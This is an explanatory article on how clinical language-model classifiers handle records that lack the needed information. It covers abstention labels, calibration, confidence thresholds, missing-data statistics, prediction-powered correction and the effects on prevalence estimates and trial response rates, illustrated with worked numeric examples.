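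A model's confidence can also depend on how it is measured. LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 0.970, but the probability of its chosen option, computed from its tokens, averaged 0.280. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so either the model gave the options nearly equal probabilities or the researchers read the probabilities at the wrong point in its output.

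### Deleting the key fact

The MedAbstain test in *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case of a record that lacks the needed information. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to find the most informative fact in each exam question and rewrite the question without it. Models then answered both the original and rewritten questions, each with and without an option to abstain.

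They measured uncertainty with *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of plausible answers instead of one answer and a number. It works in three steps:

1. Take some questions with known answers, and for each one calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new question, put every option with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

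If q is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. When a model gives "yes" 0.90, "no" 0.06 and "not documented" 0.04, the set contains only "yes". When it gives them 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, the set contains both "no" and "not documented", and the larger set indicates more uncertainty. As long as the new questions resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

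The 90% is an average over all cases, so prediction sets in the smoking cohort would meet it if they contained the correct label for 97% of the evaluable records and 74% of the records with no smoking information.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstention option raises uncertainty far more than deleting the key fact does. The table gives the average set size for five models on MedQA when they answered directly without worked examples. The questions had five options, or six with the abstention option.

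| Model | Original | Option added | Fact deleted | Both | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 | 5.39 | 8.9% | 9.1% |

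For GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and Llama, deleting the fact enlarged the set more than adding the option did. The conclusion fits the weakest models best, but for them it partly follows from the number of options. A model that can't rule out answers puts nearly every option in its set, so a sixth option enlarges the set by almost one. When GPT-4.1 nano was instructed to reason step by step, its average set grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6, which means it was as uncertain as possible both times.

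GPT-4.1 became less certain when the key fact was removed, but neither it nor the other three GPT models abstained in any version of the test. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it stated that one option was correct and included the instruction "make your best effort", which is close to an instruction to guess. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but deleting the key fact raised its abstention rate by only about 11 percentage points.

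The scoring didn't reward abstention either. The original answer still counted as correct after the deletion, so a model that rightly abstained lost an accuracy point.

Human annotators checked 49 of the shortened questions, using Qwen models for comparison. They judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 and that the other 11 were still answerable. The model abstained on 5 of the 38 and 2 of the 11, which gives the option a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%. Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that unnecessary abstention is rare, but the model abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions (18%) than on those where it should have abstained (13%). With so few questions, there is no sign that it could tell the two kinds apart.

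### Telling the model which tests are missing

A prompt can also state what is missing. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, tested this on predictions of whether hospital patients would stay over seven days, die in hospital or return within 30 days. These predictions differ from labels on a record because the outcome lies in the future and every prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. The absence of a test can still be informative, because doctors order tests for a reason.

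Ten models received the latest laboratory results of 5,000 patients and gave a probability for each outcome. The prompts came in four versions. The first left out any test that had not been done, and the second listed it as "not measured during observation window". The third left it out but instructed the model to consider why measurements might be missing. The fourth listed it as not measured and included the same instruction.

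In one example, GPT-OSS 20B inferred from the missing lactate measurement that the doctors probably did not suspect severe sepsis. That inference is fair, and the data support the general idea, because a simple statistical model predicted outcomes better when its inputs showed which tests were missing.

The language models did not benefit consistently. Mentioning the missing tests improved GPT-OSS 20B's predictions of long stays but worsened its predictions of death. Qwen3 14B's calibration error rose by more than 50% with the instruction. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit while smaller ones get worse, but none of their estimates of the effect of size was statistically significant.

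The evaluation also excluded any patient for whom at least one model did not return a readable probability. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B gave unreadable output for 613 patients in the long-stay task, compared with 112 without it. If the excluded patients were harder cases, the published calibration is better than a hospital would see.

*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, a later version of the work, compared two instructions for predicting death in specialised hospital units. One asked the model to work out why values were missing, and the other told it that a missing value meant the clinician thought the patient was stable. The table shows ECE for models of four sizes, without example patients in the prompt.

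| Model size (parameters) | Missing tests left out | Asked to work out why | Told what it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.446 |
| 8 billion | 0.318 | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| 14 billion | 0.260 | 0.283 | 0.177 |
| 32 billion | 0.297 | 0.336 | 0.225 |

Telling the model what a missing value meant helped at every size, while asking it to infer the meaning made the two largest models worse. The instruction may have helped only by making predictions more optimistic, which would improve ECE if the models had overestimated the risk of death. However, predictions tended to improve for the patients for whom the statistical model also benefited from knowing what was missing, so the language models were probably using this information to some extent. The instruction still assumes something about local practice, and would be wrong in a hospital where tests are missing because the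 laboratory is short of staff.

### Adding the label to the cohort

Suppose the model in the smoking example can now answer "not evaluable", and does so for 70% of the silent records (210) and, wrongly, for 5% of the evaluable ones (35). Suppose also that its other labels and confidences stay the same, and that within each group the labels it withholds were as accurate as those it keeps.

| Measure | "Yes" or "no" only | "Not evaluable" permitted |
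|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75.5% |
| Errors among labelled records | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| Errors as a share of all records | 15.5% | 6.9% |
| Premature judgments | 300 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Unnecessary abstentions | 0 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| ECE of the "yes" and "no" labels | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, labelled silent records | 0.30 | 0.30 |

About 69 errors remain among the 755 labelled records, and 36 of them come from the 90 silent records that the model still labelled. The not-evaluable option removed about 86 errors. It also removed about 159 labels that matched the patient's true status, but 126 of those were guesses about silent records.

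Adding the not-evaluable option lowered ECE from 0.090 to 0.036 by removing badly calibrated records from the calculation. The model's confidence did not change for any of the 755 records that kept their label, and ECE for those records was already 0.036 before the change. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model became better calibrated. A "no" with a confidence of 0.90 for a record that lacks the relevant information is as misleading as before.

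Even a model that abstained at random would make fewer errors as a share of all records, so a fall in that share alone is weak evidence of good judgment. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o got 13.4% of all questions wrong when it could abstain, but it answered fewer than half of the questions, and 30.9% of those answers were wrong.

### Label or threshold

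A team can keep the forced labels and discard those below a confidence threshold, instead of adding a not-evaluable label. Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of records that keep a label. If the confidence is informative, it also lowers *risk*, the error rate among the remaining labels. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a *risk–coverage curve*. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

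The curve helps prevent unfair comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe one model that attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% right. Neither is obviously better at abstaining, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage.

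How well selective labelling works depends heavily on the quality of the confidence score. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports risk at 80% coverage for three methods on one clinical dataset: 0.13, 0.40 and 0.59. With the middle method, risk rose and fell as coverage grew, and abstaining discarded about as many right labels as wrong ones. But part of the best method's advantage came from more accurate labels, not from a better choice of which to withhold. Even if every label withheld by the worst method had been right, 47% of all its labels would have been wrong, compared with 21% for the best.

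In the smoking cohort as described so far, a threshold would win easily. A cut-off of 0.92 would remove all 300 silent records and nothing else, leaving an error rate of 5%. That is only because every record has its group's average confidence. Real scores overlap, so here is a more realistic version with the same averages:

| Records | Confidence 0.98 | Confidence 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluable | 560 | 140 |
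| Silent | 140 | 160 |

Suppose the model's confidence is accurate for evaluable records, but its labels for silent records are 60% right at either confidence level. The team can then use a confidence threshold of 0.90, the explicit not-evaluable label, or both.

| Policy | Coverage | Errors among labelled records | Silent records still labelled | Evaluable records without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
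| Forced labels | 100% | 15.5% | 300 | 0 |
| Threshold | 70.0% | 9.6% | 140 | 140 |
| Explicit label | 75.5% | 9.2% | 90 | 35 |
| Both | 57.4% | 4.8% | 42 | 168 |

The explicit label has a slightly lower error rate than the threshold and keeps more records. If the threshold instead kept 75.5% of the records, by adding some of the low-confidence ones at random, its error rate would be 11.0%. The threshold would do better with a better confidence score or a model that rarely chose "not evaluable", so these invented numbers don't show which method is better in general.

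The confidence threshold and the "not evaluable" option withhold different records. A threshold catches labels that the model was unsure of, for whatever reason, but misses records that lack the information but that the model confidently labels "no". Used together, the two methods sort the records by what should happen next. Of the 245 records labelled "not evaluable", the model mislabelled 35, and the other 210 need another source, such as the GP's letter. The 181 low-confidence records are worth rereading, and for 133 of them the answer is in the note.

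Some evaluations already record this difference. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a judge model that labels a reply "unanswerable" if it cites missing information and "abstain" if it declines for any other reason. The label depends on the tested model's explanation, which may be false, as it was for Ling and colleagues' solvable puzzles.

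The team can change a threshold later without running the model again, which is a clear practical advantage. Writing a threshold into the prompt doesn't give the team the same control. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given value. Adding a line that permitted only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

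The models Moon tested hardly reacted to the threshold, even when they were given the probability that the answer was correct and only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose.

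When the threshold is applied outside the model, a stricter one never increases coverage, but it may still select records poorly. When Moon fitted the confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line. A hospital should expect the same problem with a threshold set on another hospital's notes. The usual remedy is to set the threshold on held-out local data. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes trying every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeping the one with the lowest combined penalty for unnecessary abstentions and uncaught errors. If a wrong label is worse than a missing one, Chow's rule gives the threshold directly, provided the probabilities are right.

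Developers can also train a model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, with a confidence threshold on the original model. At the same coverage, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold with the best confidence score. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because training had also taught it to answer more questions correctly. Its coverage barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, so a team would have to accept whatever coverage it got.

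These comparisons used factual questions, where the reason to abstain is that the answer is probably wrong, rather than clinical notes that don't contain the answer. JEV's probabilities were least accurate on the notes where it most often failed to identify that the answer was missing. Nobody seems to have compared a not-evaluable label with a confidence threshold at the same coverage on real records in which human annotators have marked the missing information.

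### What an evaluation should report

Most evaluations of medical language models leave out calibration altogether, according to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field. For a classifier that may answer "not evaluable", a calibration figure isn't enough anyway. A reader needs the following to judge one:

- The full table of reference labels against model labels, as counts. Most of the other rates follow from it, and it shows how many silent records the test contained.
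- Coverage, together with errors both among labelled records and among all records.
- Premature judgments as a share of the records that lack the answer, and unnecessary abstentions as a share of those that determine it.
- How the researchers obtained the confidence, and what it refers to when the label is "not evaluable".
- ECE with its bins and the direction of the error, separately for evaluable and silent records. A comparison with and without the option should use the same records both times.
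- Confident errors at more than one value of τ, with the denominator.
- Risk at a few fixed levels of coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, uses 80% and 90%. If there is a threshold, the report should name the data used to choose it.
- The number of unreadable replies and how the researchers counted them.
- The exact wording of the prompt and of the option, since "insufficient information" and "none of the above" can be true of different questions.

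## Effects on prevalence estimates and clinical studies

Researchers usually collect labels to answer another question, such as what share of patients smoke or whether smokers recover more slowly. How they treat records that don't mention smoking can change both answers.

In a new invented cohort of 1,000 patients, the notes record smoking status for 600, of whom 240 smoke. The other 400 records don't mention smoking, but 100 of those patients also smoke, so the true prevalence is 34%. If the model labels all 600 documented records correctly, the prevalence estimate depends only on how the other 400 are handled.

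| Treatment of the silent records | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as non-smokers | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| Leave them out | 240 ÷ 600 | 40% |
| Force a label, and half come out "yes" | (240 + 200) ÷ 1,000 | 44% |
| Assume nothing about them | 240 ÷ 1,000 to 640 ÷ 1,000 | 24% to 64% |

None of the single figures is right. A larger cohort would not help, because 100,000 patients with the same pattern of notes would give the same results. The range in the last row must include the true value, but it is too wide for most purposes.

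A few phone calls would narrow it a lot. Suppose the researchers choose 80 of the 400 silent patients at random, ask them whether they smoke, and find 20 smokers. That is 25%, which implies 100 smokers among the 400 and brings the estimate to 34%. Its standard error is

0.4 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80) = 0.019

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 30% to 38%. The interval for the larger population that the 1,000 patients came from is slightly wider, 29.5% to 38.5%.

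This works only if the 80 are a random sample and they answer. If 16 of them never answer the phone, those 16 represent 80 of the silent patients, and the prevalence is again uncertain by up to 8 percentage points.

### Why silence is rarely random

Leaving out the silent records gave 40% because doctors recorded smoking status for 71% of the smokers (240 of 340) but only 55% of the non-smokers (360 of 660). Statisticians distinguish three situations:

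- **Missing completely at random.** Every patient has the same chance of a gap, as when a computer fault deletes notes indiscriminately.
- **Missing at random.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value. If R = 1 means that the note states the value, Y is the value and X is everything else on record, then P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).
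- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the missing value even among patients who look the same in the data.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, since the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data account for it. Suppose the cohort came from two wards:

| Ward | Patients | Smoking documented | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 600 | 450, of whom 225 smoke (50%) | 150, of whom 75 smoke (50%) |
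| Orthopaedics | 400 | 150, of whom 15 smoke (10%) | 250, of whom 25 smoke (10%) |

Within each ward, whether a record gives smoking status is unrelated to whether the patient smokes. An analyst who applies each ward's documented rate to the whole ward gets 300 + 40 = 340 smokers, which is correct. But if doctors in both wards were more likely to record smoking status when the patient smoked, the same calculation would be wrong. The 600 documented records could look identical in either case, so the analyst cannot tell from them which assumption is true.

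Whether a value is missing from a clinical record often depends on the value itself. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) consider many measurements in health records likely to be missing not at random, because a doctor has to decide to order them. Only 45 of their 1,000 primary care patients had a result for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Doctors presumably ordered the test mostly when they suspected inflammation, so the average of those 45 results would be a poor estimate of the average for the other 955 patients. Sicker patients also see doctors more often, which creates more notes and more chances to record any given fact.

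However, sicker patients do not always have fuller records. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.2 million US lung cancer patients, 71% of whom lacked at least one variable of interest. Patients with missing data had lower two-year survival, so a study that left out incomplete records would make lung cancer look less deadly than it is.

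### What a complete table hides

Forced labels give the analyst a table with 1,000 rows and no gaps. The usual formula for a confidence interval then gives 41% to 47%, which excludes the true prevalence of 34%. Because nothing marks the 400 guesses, the analyst can't calculate the range of 24% to 64%, and software for handling missing data will treat the table as complete.

Forced labels can also give the right total while misclassifying many individual patients. If the model had picked 100 patients at random from those whose records don't mention smoking and labelled them smokers, the estimated prevalence would have been 34%, but only about 25 of those 100 would actually smoke.

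Missing information can also bias comparisons between groups. For example, the same cohort could consist of 500 patients who were readmitted to the hospital within a year and 500 who were not. Each group has 170 smokers, so smoking is not associated with readmission. But readmitted patients have more notes, so smoking status is recorded for 80% of them, compared with 40% of the others. The *odds ratio* in the table is the ratio of smokers to non-smokers in the readmitted group divided by the same ratio in the other group, so 1 means no association.

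| Treatment of the silent records | Smokers, readmitted | Smokers, not readmitted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True status known | 170 of 500 (34%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 1.0 |
| Count them all as non-smokers | 160 of 500 (32%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 2.5 |
| Leave them out | 160 of 400 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Force a label, and half come out "yes" | 210 of 500 (42%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 0.85 |

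Counting patients whose records don't mention smoking as non-smokers makes smoking look like a strong risk factor for readmission, while forcing the model to label them as smokers or non-smokers makes smoking look mildly protective. Excluding these patients gives the right comparison here but the wrong prevalence.

The size and direction of such a bias may depend on which language model a researcher chooses, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Gemini leaned towards "yes" on ambiguous discharge summaries and Sonnet leaned towards "no", which suggests that two teams using different models could reach opposite conclusions from the same notes.

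Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, studied 1,026 cancer patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy tissue. They asked whether patients with an existing autoimmune disease had more of these side effects. Based on diagnosis codes, these patients appeared to have more, with a *hazard ratio* (the ratio between two groups' rates of an event over time) of 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09). The association disappeared when experts reviewed every chart, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29).

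The labels came from codes rather than a language model, but they followed the closed reading, treating a missing code as "no". The codes identified only 26.3% of the 80 patients who had an autoimmune disease. They also wrongly indicated side effects in two thirds of the patients who had none. The false association may have arisen because patients who visit doctors frequently collect more codes for both autoimmune disease and side effects, although Xie and colleagues did not test this.

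Survival studies treat a missing record of death as no death by design, because they usually count a patient with no recorded death as alive at the last contact. In a breast cancer study, *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a language model found 41 survival events and human reviewers found 11. The model left cancer stage blank more often, for 12.2% of patients compared with 3.1%. The event counts don't show which method was right, but the two would clearly give different survival curves. By contrast, *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* reports curves almost identical to the true ones, using 160 synthetic patient letters. Synthetic letters probably have fewer gaps than real records, so this result is stronger evidence that a model can extract dates than that it can handle missing ones.

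### Filling gaps from elsewhere in the record

A fact missing from one part of a record may be in another. Balaji and colleagues tried to determine whether lung cancer had spread in 675 patients whose registry entries were incomplete. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, read the patients' clinical notes and had to answer "yes" or "no". It answered "yes" for 302 patients (44.7%).

The researchers checked 20 patients and found that all 10 "no" labels and 8 of the 10 "yes" labels were right. With so few checks, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, based on the 95% limits for each group of ten. Balaji and colleagues note that 44.7% is close to the 41% among patients with complete registry entries, but this is weak support because patients with missing entries may differ from the rest.

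The yes-or-no format also doesn't show how many of the 373 "no" labels came from notes that didn't mention spread. This matters because the researchers attributed 6 of MedGemma's 23 errors in the main test to missing text. However, they call the recovery analysis exploratory and propose using the model to select notes for human review rather than to decide the label.

Lotspeich and colleagues used a language model more indirectly. Their score for wear and tear on the body covers ten measurements and is the share of a patient's available ones that are unhealthy. When a measurement was missing, a program searched the patient's diagnosis codes for a related condition. For instance, if a patient had been diagnosed with diabetes, a missing blood sugar result counted as unhealthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested extra search terms but received no patient data, and two clinicians reviewed the codes that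 its terms matched.

The program filled 531 of the 4,009 missing values (13%). In a subset of 100 patients, the program and expert reviewers who read the charts each filled 45 values, but not the same ones. For C-reactive protein, the program filled 28 values and the reviewers filled 10.

The program filled gaps only with "unhealthy" values, because a diagnosis can indicate an abnormal result but the absence of a diagnosis does not prove a normal one. If a patient has 6 known measurements and 2 are unhealthy, the score is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Filling one gap makes it 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Filling can therefore raise a score but never lower it, and the median for all 1,000 patients rose from 0.333 to 0.375. The new scores may still be closer to the truth, but the values still missing include an even larger share of healthy ones than before.

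### Analysing the not-evaluable labels

A team that kept its not-evaluable labels should first separate gaps in the record from software failures. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of prostate scans, will code all model-extracted variables as missing if extraction keeps failing for a patient. That is much better than guessing, but a separate code for software failures would be safer. If long records cause more failures, for example, sicker patients will have more missing data because their records tend to be longer, and rerunning the software could fill those gaps.

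A complete-case analysis uses only patients with a substantive label. For a prevalence, this assumes that the omitted patients resemble the rest, which they did not in the smoking cohort. For an association, the assumption can be weaker. The readmission comparison gave the correct odds ratio because, in both groups, smokers were 1.29 times as likely as non-smokers to have their status documented. If that factor had differed between the groups, the odds ratio would have been wrong.

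The analyst can add a missing category by treating "not documented" as a third smoking status. This is reasonable for predicting outcomes if doctors keep omitting the same information for the same reasons. It is much less suitable for adjusting a comparison of two treatments for smoking, because the "not documented" group mixes 100 smokers with 300 non-smokers, and any difference in smoking between the treatments within that group remains uncorrected.

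**Multiple imputation.** The analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values:

1. Use the documented records to build a statistical model that predicts smoking from the other variables, including the outcome under study.
2. Fill each gap with a random draw from the predicted probabilities, and repeat this to make, say, 20 completed tables.
3. Analyse every table and average the results. The variance of the average is W + (1 + 1/m)B, where W is the mean variance within the tables, B is the variance between them and m is the number of tables.

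The usual version of multiple imputation assumes that values are missing at random given the variables in the prediction. In the two-ward example, it estimates about 34% if the prediction includes the ward and about 40% if it doesn't. A forced label resembles an imputation, but the language model fills each gap only once, in a way nobody specified, so the variation between tables (B) is lost.

**Bounds.** The analyst calculates the result for every possible value of the missing facts, assuming only that the documented labels are right. If s is the share of silent patients who smoke, the prevalence is 0.24 + 0.4s. A reader who believes silent patients smoke no more often than documented ones can cap s at 0.40, which narrows the range to between 24% and 40%.

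### Correcting labels with a checked sample

If a team can establish the true value for some patients, it can compare those values with the model's, measure the model's error, and subtract it from the overall estimate. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* presents it as a way to use cheap predictions when measuring the real outcome for everyone would be too expensive.

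In the smoking cohort, forced labels gave a prevalence of 44%. Suppose the model had labelled 40 of the 80 patients in the phone survey as smokers, but only 20 smoked. Its prevalence estimate for silent patients would then be 25 percentage points too high. These patients make up 40% of the cohort, so the corrected estimate for the whole cohort would be 10 points lower, at 34%.

The phone survey alone gave the same estimate with less uncertainty. If the model's guesses were unrelated to who smokes, subtracting them adds noise and widens the 95% interval from 30–38% to about 28–40%. Newer versions of the method therefore give the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, and zero weight when they are useless, so that the estimate uses only the checked sample.

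*Design-based supervised learning* corrects each record instead of the total. Every record gets the value

model label + (true value − model label) ÷ probability of checking

with the second part applied only to checked records. The team checked one silent patient in five, so a non-smoker whom the model had labelled a smoker gets 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4. That is meaningless for one patient, but the 400 values for silent patients add up to 100, the right number of smokers. The method needs no assumption about why doctors left smoking out, because the team itself chose whom to check and knows the probabilities.

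*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that correcting only the checked labels can leave bias in the results. Here, correcting the 80 checked labels and keeping the other 320 would give 240 + 20 + 160 = 420 smokers, or 42%, so most of the error would remain.

The number of records to check is less clear. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which concerns business research, recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), no formula shows when debiasing methods are better than collecting more expert labels.

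Checking a fixed percentage of patients is risky when the condition is rare. Xie and colleagues extended prediction-powered inference to survival data and tested it by hiding most of their expert labels. With about 15% of patients fully checked, their estimates were close to those from the full chart review. But the confidence interval for autoimmune disease was only 6.0% narrower than with the checked patients alone. That sample would contain about 12 patients with an autoimmune disease, and the codes missed most of them, so the codes could add little information. In simulations with 10% of outcomes checked, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time. At the highest error level, intervals based only on error-prone labels almost never contained it.

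How an answer is checked matters even more when the record lacks the information. Two experts who reread a note that doesn't mention smoking can confirm only that the information is missing. Finding out whether the patient smokes requires another source, such as a phone call or the GP's letter. The opposite problem arose in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, because its annotators had used data tables as well as written reports. The researchers therefore added a model-based check of whether the text contained enough evidence for each answer.

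Researchers who buy extracted data may not receive any checked records. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, proposes that the seller report how the extracted values relate to the true ones. For a single yes-or-no variable, the seller would report the share of true cases among patients labelled "yes" minus the share among those labelled "no". If the model guesses at random when a record doesn't mention smoking, the smoking cohort has 290 smokers among 440 "yes" labels (66%) and 50 among 560 "no" labels (9%), a difference of 0.57. A true hazard ratio of 2.0 for smokers would then appear as about 1.5, and dividing its logarithm by 0.57 recovers a ratio of roughly 2.

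Accuracy figures are not enough to correct for extraction errors when an analysis includes several extracted variables. Two systems with the same precision and recall may need different corrections, because an error in one variable can be related to the true value of another.

Sondhi's correction also assumes that the label is unrelated to the outcome once a patient's true status is known. The readmission example violates this assumption because readmitted patients had better documentation. Treating missing information as "no" gave an odds ratio of 2.5, and the same kind of correction would raise it to about 2.8, further from the true value of 1.

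### Which patients count in a response rate

Cancer trials have an official rule for patients whose response cannot be evaluated. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have a complete or partial response, 50 do not respond and 20 are not evaluable. The response rate is 30% among all 100 patients and 37.5% among the 80 evaluable patients.

RECIST 1.1, the guideline by Eisenhauer and colleagues, calls for the 30% response rate. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* explains that this rate is the number of complete and partial responses divided by the number of eligible patients in the trial. The guideline also states that a trial's conclusions should not be based on a selected "evaluable" subset.

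The rule has the same effect as counting every not-evaluable patient as a non-responder. This is reasonable because patients often miss a scan after becoming too ill to attend, and losing track of them could otherwise raise a trial's response rate. In *Combining a Universal Telomerase Based Cancer Vaccine With Ipilimumab*, a melanoma trial with 12 patients, 4 of the 9 evaluable patients responded. The three not-evaluable patients had all got worse clinically, so the published 33% (4 of 12) is a fairer summary than 44% (4 of 9).

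Some trial reports include response rates both with and without the patients who were not assessed. *Efficacy and safety of anlotinib hydrochloride combined with concurrent radiotherapy* reports 22 responses among patients with cervical cancer, which is 35.5% of all 62 patients and 41.5% of the 53 who were assessed.

The rule makes less sense for routine care, where doctors may never have planned to measure tumours by RECIST. In *Efficacy and safety of 177Lu‑DOTATATE in patients with advanced pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours*, only 62 of 110 patients had a RECIST assessment, and 25 of them (40.3%) responded. Counting the other 48 as failures would lower the response rate to 22.7%, but the treating doctors judged that 54 of 100 patients had responded. The patients with and without RECIST data were similar in demographics, tumour type and time since diagnosis, which makes the 40.3% more credible,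 though the treatment could still have worked better in one group than in the other.

A language model with no not-evaluable label would bypass the rule. If it labelled 8 of the 20 not-evaluable patients as responders, the rate would be 38%, and the results would not show that any data were missing. Ordinary errors also affect the rate. In the test by Mergen and colleagues, radiologists had recorded a complete or partial response in 64 of 142 reports. The study's precision and recall figures imply that the model labelled 79 reports as responses with the simplest prompt and 63 when it reasoned step by step. The count of 63 is close to the radiologists' 64 partly because errors cancelled out, as 6 of the model's 11 "complete response" labels were wrong.

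A few such errors can change the result of a small trial. Phase II trials test whether a treatment shows promise. The ORP Manual's *Response Assessment* (2025), a guide for trial staff, warns that these trials stop early when few patients respond. Errors in recording responses could therefore end the trial of an effective drug or expose more patients to an ineffective one.

### Leaving indeterminate reports out of the test

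Researchers may also remove unclear cases before testing a model. In *Inferring cancer disease response from radiology reports using large language models*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained models to classify scan reports as no evidence of disease, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. They excluded reports with indeterminate findings and any report that annotators could not label with certainty. The best basic model, GatorTron, correctly classified 89.2% of the test reports and 33 of 37 reports from a separate trial.

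The 89.2% is the accuracy on reports that experts could classify. A hospital's reports would include indeterminate ones, and the model would have to put those in one of the four categories. If none of the four is correct for an indeterminate report, accuracy on all reports is 0.892 × (1 − x), where x is the share that are indeterminate. It falls to 80% if x is 10% and to 71% if x is 20%. The training data also excluded indeterminate reports, so the model could not learn from them what such reports look like.

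Tan and colleagues suggest using the labels to calculate progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. If a model judges a report prematurely and wrongly labels it "progressive disease", that one label ends the patient's progression-free time. Patients in the study had an average of six reports each. If each report had a 2% chance of being falsely labeled as progression, about 11% of patients with six reports would get at least one false label.

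Leaving out indeterminate reports is reasonable if someone will also remove them, by the same standard, before the model is used. Otherwise, the researchers could run the model on the excluded reports and publish how often it gave each label. This would require no reference labels, and a high share of "progressive disease" would be a reason for caution about using the output in a survival study.
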